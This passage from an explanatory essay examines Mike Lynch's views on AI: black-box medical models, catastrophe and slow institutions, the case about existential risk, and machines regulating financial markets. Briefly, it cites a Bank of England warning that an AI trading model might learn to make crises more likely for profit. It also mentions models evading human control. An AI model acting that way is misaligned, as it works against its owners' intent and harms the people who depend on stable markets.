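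The other two were biased results and the need to explain how a system reached its answer. Only Artificial Lawyer reports the remark on bias, paraphrasing him as saying that machine learning might extract information that "may appear to be biased". It is unclear whether he meant that the results would be unfair or would only look unfair. Both accounts include the need for explanations, although the parliamentary group's report misprints it as "expandability".

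Five years earlier, in his talk at Nesta, Lynch had been willing to accept a medical black box if its treatments made patients better. Kelnar's evidence includes a case that shows what can go wrong. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tested programs that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The programs recommended sending home patients who also had asthma, because the records showed that these patients were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they got extra attention.

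Suppose 5 of 100 asthma patients died in intensive care, and 10 of 100 other patients died on an ordinary ward. A program trained only on the diagnoses and deaths would calculate that asthma halves the risk of death. That matches the data, but following the program's advice could still kill people. A doctor who could see that the program counted asthma as a good sign would know at once that something was wrong. If the program were a black box, the hospital might find out only after it had started sending asthma patients home.

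## Did he take AI catastrophe seriously, and what did he want from government?

Lynch joked about AI turning on humanity, but he did not think the future was safe. In a 2015 Wired profile, he made light of the Terminator and of Skynet, the military AI in those films that tries to exterminate people. In January 2017 Sharpe asked him whether he foresaw any catastrophe. Lynch laughed and said there was "lots of room for catastrophe ahead", with enough scenarios to fill the next four hours. He gave Sharpe only one argument, which was unrelated to Skynet.

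### Ancient emotions, medieval institutions

The argument came from the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson. In Lynch's version, people still have the anxiety, hate and love of cave dwellers. Their institutions, such as the nation state and the legal system, are medieval, and they have "the technology of the gods". Lynch told Sharpe that much of the difficulty in the world comes from these three things "moving at different speeds" and rubbing against each other. He said politicians struggled to make the right decisions to keep the lights on and to tax money that moves around the world. He had already used the argument in his May 2014 lecture at the Royal Society, where he spoke of tectonic plates (Clarke 2014, *Why we need to embrace uncertainty*).

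According to Clarke's report, the computing power of smartphones doubles every twelve months. At that rate, if a law takes four years to draft and pass, phones will be sixteen times as powerful when it comes into force as they were when drafting began. If the doubling time fell to six months, they would be 256 times as powerful, and parliament would have to pass the law in two years to keep the increase to sixteenfold.

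But institutions can lag behind technology without doing harm. English contract law is centuries old and copes fairly well with internet sales, because it deals with promises, whatever people write them on. Lynch's argument also depends on something going badly wrong before institutions catch up. The lag is most worrying when nobody can repair the damage, as with a disaster that kills millions. By contrast, a government that is slow to tax a new kind of company can still tax it later.

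The complaint is still common. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that governments were struggling to keep pace with AI, and mentioned risks to jobs, security and equality, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns No Government Is Prepared for AI Shift* (2026).

When asked for his biggest fear at the 2014 lecture, Lynch gave two. One was another shock to the financial system. The other came from the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* suggested, in Lynch's words, "a Moore's law of terrorism", after the rule that computer chips improve exponentially. Attacking a country once took an army that everybody could see gathering on the border. By Lynch's figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about 100 people and $200,000, and he expected technology to let three people do "some pretty bad things".

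Small groups are also harder to catch. If each member of a plot has a 1% chance of giving it away, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of keeping the secret, while a group of three has a 97% chance. This is the closest Lynch is known to have come to describing how new technology could kill people on a large scale, and in his example the technology does what its users want.

Another questioner suggested that people were frightened because they thought AI would replace them. Lynch talked about cybersecurity and information overload, and said he was "more worried about who drives the agenda". When he said he wanted people to take back control from technology, he was talking about the time they spend answering emails.

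So he worried that societies would fail to adapt, which is different from fearing that machines will escape human control. Faster and better institutions would help with both, but preventing a loss of control also requires working out how to make a very capable machine do what people want, a technical problem that improving parliament won't solve.

### "Way beyond"

In the May 2020 webinar, Lynch explained why he thought humanlike machines were a long way off. He distinguished narrow AI, which solves one kind of problem, such as recognising speech or finding a clause in a contract, from broad AI, which "can do everything". Broad AI was "way beyond" the technology of the time, according to Luminance. He added that a machine meant to solve 100% of a problem "will fail as humans are incredible".

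This is sensible advice for designing software. If a program reads 10,000 contracts and gets 99% of them right, it makes 100 mistakes. A lawyer may catch most of them if the program can flag the doubtful contracts for review. If the program has to decide every case itself, the mistakes stay in the results and nobody knows where they are. The remark is weak as a prediction about AI in general, because humans being incredible does not show that machines will never match them. The remark also suited Luminance, whose software left the final decision to lawyers.

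These remarks could support a case against worrying about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Lynch never made this case, but it would run as follows:

1. Only a broad AI could escape human control for good.
2. Broad AI is far beyond present technology.
3. Machines that try to do a whole job without people fail, so people will remain necessary.
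4. Technology is already changing faster than governments can handle, and this does harm now.
5. Governments should therefore deal with present harms and leave existential risk until later.

Lynch said something close to the second and fourth premises, but the first premise and the conclusion are not his. The third stretches a remark about legal software. It is also the easiest to attack, because people could remain necessary to a system they no longer direct, just as cleaners are necessary to a company but do not control it.

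The conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true, because a distant danger may need early work. If broad AI is thirty years away and learning to control it takes twenty-five, the work has to begin within five years. Nobody knows either number, which is a reason to begin sooner. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, asked in 2023 how people could keep power for ever over "entities more powerful than you", and said that researchers without an answer should stop, according to The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*. That March, he and Elon Musk had signed an open letter warning of an "out-of-control race". There is no record of Lynch signing that letter or a 2015 letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

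Some British parliamentarians had taken up the subject by 2017. Nine days after Lynch's hearing, the group he had addressed held a joint meeting with another group on "How do we make AI safe for humans?", according to APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Rees, the source of Lynch's terrorism example, chaired the meeting, and the speakers included Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

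Wilson's argument, which led Lynch to expect catastrophe, supports working on existential risk early rather than leaving it until later. If institutions are as slow as Lynch believed, they need more time to prepare.

The usual reply is that people AI is already harming should come first. Confino (2023), in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about. This argument is persuasive when work on present harms and work on future ones compete for the same few experts, since the present harm is certain and the future one is not. Often they do not compete, because a regulator that makes companies test a model before release can look for both biased medical advice and attempts to evade human control. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, think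 that companies that call their own products an existential risk owe the public more than a promise of growth.

The reply also becomes less convincing as the danger gets closer. "Way beyond" was fair for the products Lynch was backing in May 2020. But that same month OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each. By 2023 ChatGPT had passed exams, and The Independent reported Russell's warning that a similar system could form part of a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

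Lynch defined broad AI as AI that can do everything, and the models of 2026 cannot. But a single model can draft a contract, write software and translate a letter, which Lynch would have counted as separate problems for narrow AI. Current AI is therefore much broader than anything Lynch was selling, and the second premise is no longer a good reason to wait.

### "Regulation of the machines by the machines"

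According to APPG AI, Lynch told the July 2017 hearing that trading programs were using more and more AI, and that "regulation of the machines by the machines" seemed the only way to keep pace with them. Artificial Lawyer reports a slightly more cautious wording: "we may need markets to be regulated by AI".

He had worried about this since at least 2014, when he told his Royal Society audience that the financial system was "completely out of control". He called it a feedback system whose stability nobody had thought about. One program's sale lowers the price, the lower price makes another program sell, and so on. He said humans were too slow to intervene, so the only solution was to turn to technology again, which put us "slightly in a pact with the devil".

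The American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what he meant. In 14 seconds, high-speed trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to a joint report by the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (2010). They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth while the price fell. A human supervisor would barely have had time to work out what was happening. The exchange's computer then stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

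So a machine had regulated other machines seven years before Lynch proposed it, but it used a rule that people had written. Such a rule covers only what its writers foresaw, a weakness Lynch saw in hand-written search rules. A program that learns from examples might also notice a manipulator who spreads an attack over hundreds of small orders, none of which breaks a rule.

But the supervisor becomes part of the feedback system. If trading programs learn that it halts the market after a 5% fall, they may sell at 4% to get out before the halt, and their sales may cause the fall that the halt was meant to contain. The supervisor would also have few real crashes to learn from. If every exchange used the same one, a single mistake could stop them all.

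A person should therefore be able to overrule the machine, but Lynch wanted a machine because people are too slow. One solution is to let the machine take only steps that are easy to reverse. An unnecessary five-second pause does little harm, whereas a fine or a forced sale can ruin a firm and can wait for a human decision. Lynch is not known to have said how much power he would give the machine.

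In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI trading models might all sell at once in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. That would be a small case of a machine pursuing its goal in a way its owners never intended, a kind of danger Lynch otherwise treated as a subject for films.

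### Jet engines and the NHS

Outside finance, Lynch mostly wanted the government to help build large British technology companies and keep them British. He told The Spectator in 2021 that 99% of the time "the government doesn't need to intervene", but that a few technologies were so fundamental that it should keep an eye on them. He thought Darktrace's kind of work was as important as jet engines. He said that when American companies buy British ones, the decisions move to Silicon Valley, and he pointed to DeepMind's arguments with Google. He also returned to his worry about health records, saying that if a company uses NHS data to make a product, the NHS "should get the best price".

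He was willing to use the law for this. When the American drug company Pfizer was trying to buy AstraZeneca in 2014, he said Pfizer should have to agree legally not to move the British company's intellectual property abroad, and to commit in advance to research spending in the UK. He thought the country could set terms because taxpayers had paid for the underlying science. He also told Sharpe that under British rules the board of his own company, Autonomy, could do almost nothing to stop Hewlett-Packard from taking it over.

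Darktrace was also sold to an American firm, Thoma Bravo. Lynch and his wife still owned shares in Darktrace when the two firms agreed the deal.

All these proposals concern who owns a technology and what it costs. There is no record of Lynch calling for safety tests, licences or limits on what AI companies may build. Nor is there any record of him taking a general position on whether to rely on law or on the industry's restraint. He did not look to the law to save privacy either. In 2014 he said of privacy, "It's gone, so get over it", though he added that he was not calling this good or bad.

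Two recordings may contain more, though no transcript of either is known. The Critic's podcast *Why is Britain good at R&D* covers technology policy and post-Brexit regulation. Times Tech's *Mike Lynch’s first post-acquittal interview*, from July 2024, spends less than two minutes on advising start-ups and "the public conversation about AI", according to its listing.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, has promised regulation and other measures to deal with "material risks" to jobs and national security, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026). Lynch wanted ministers to pay more attention to national security, but he is not known to have asked for rules to protect jobs.
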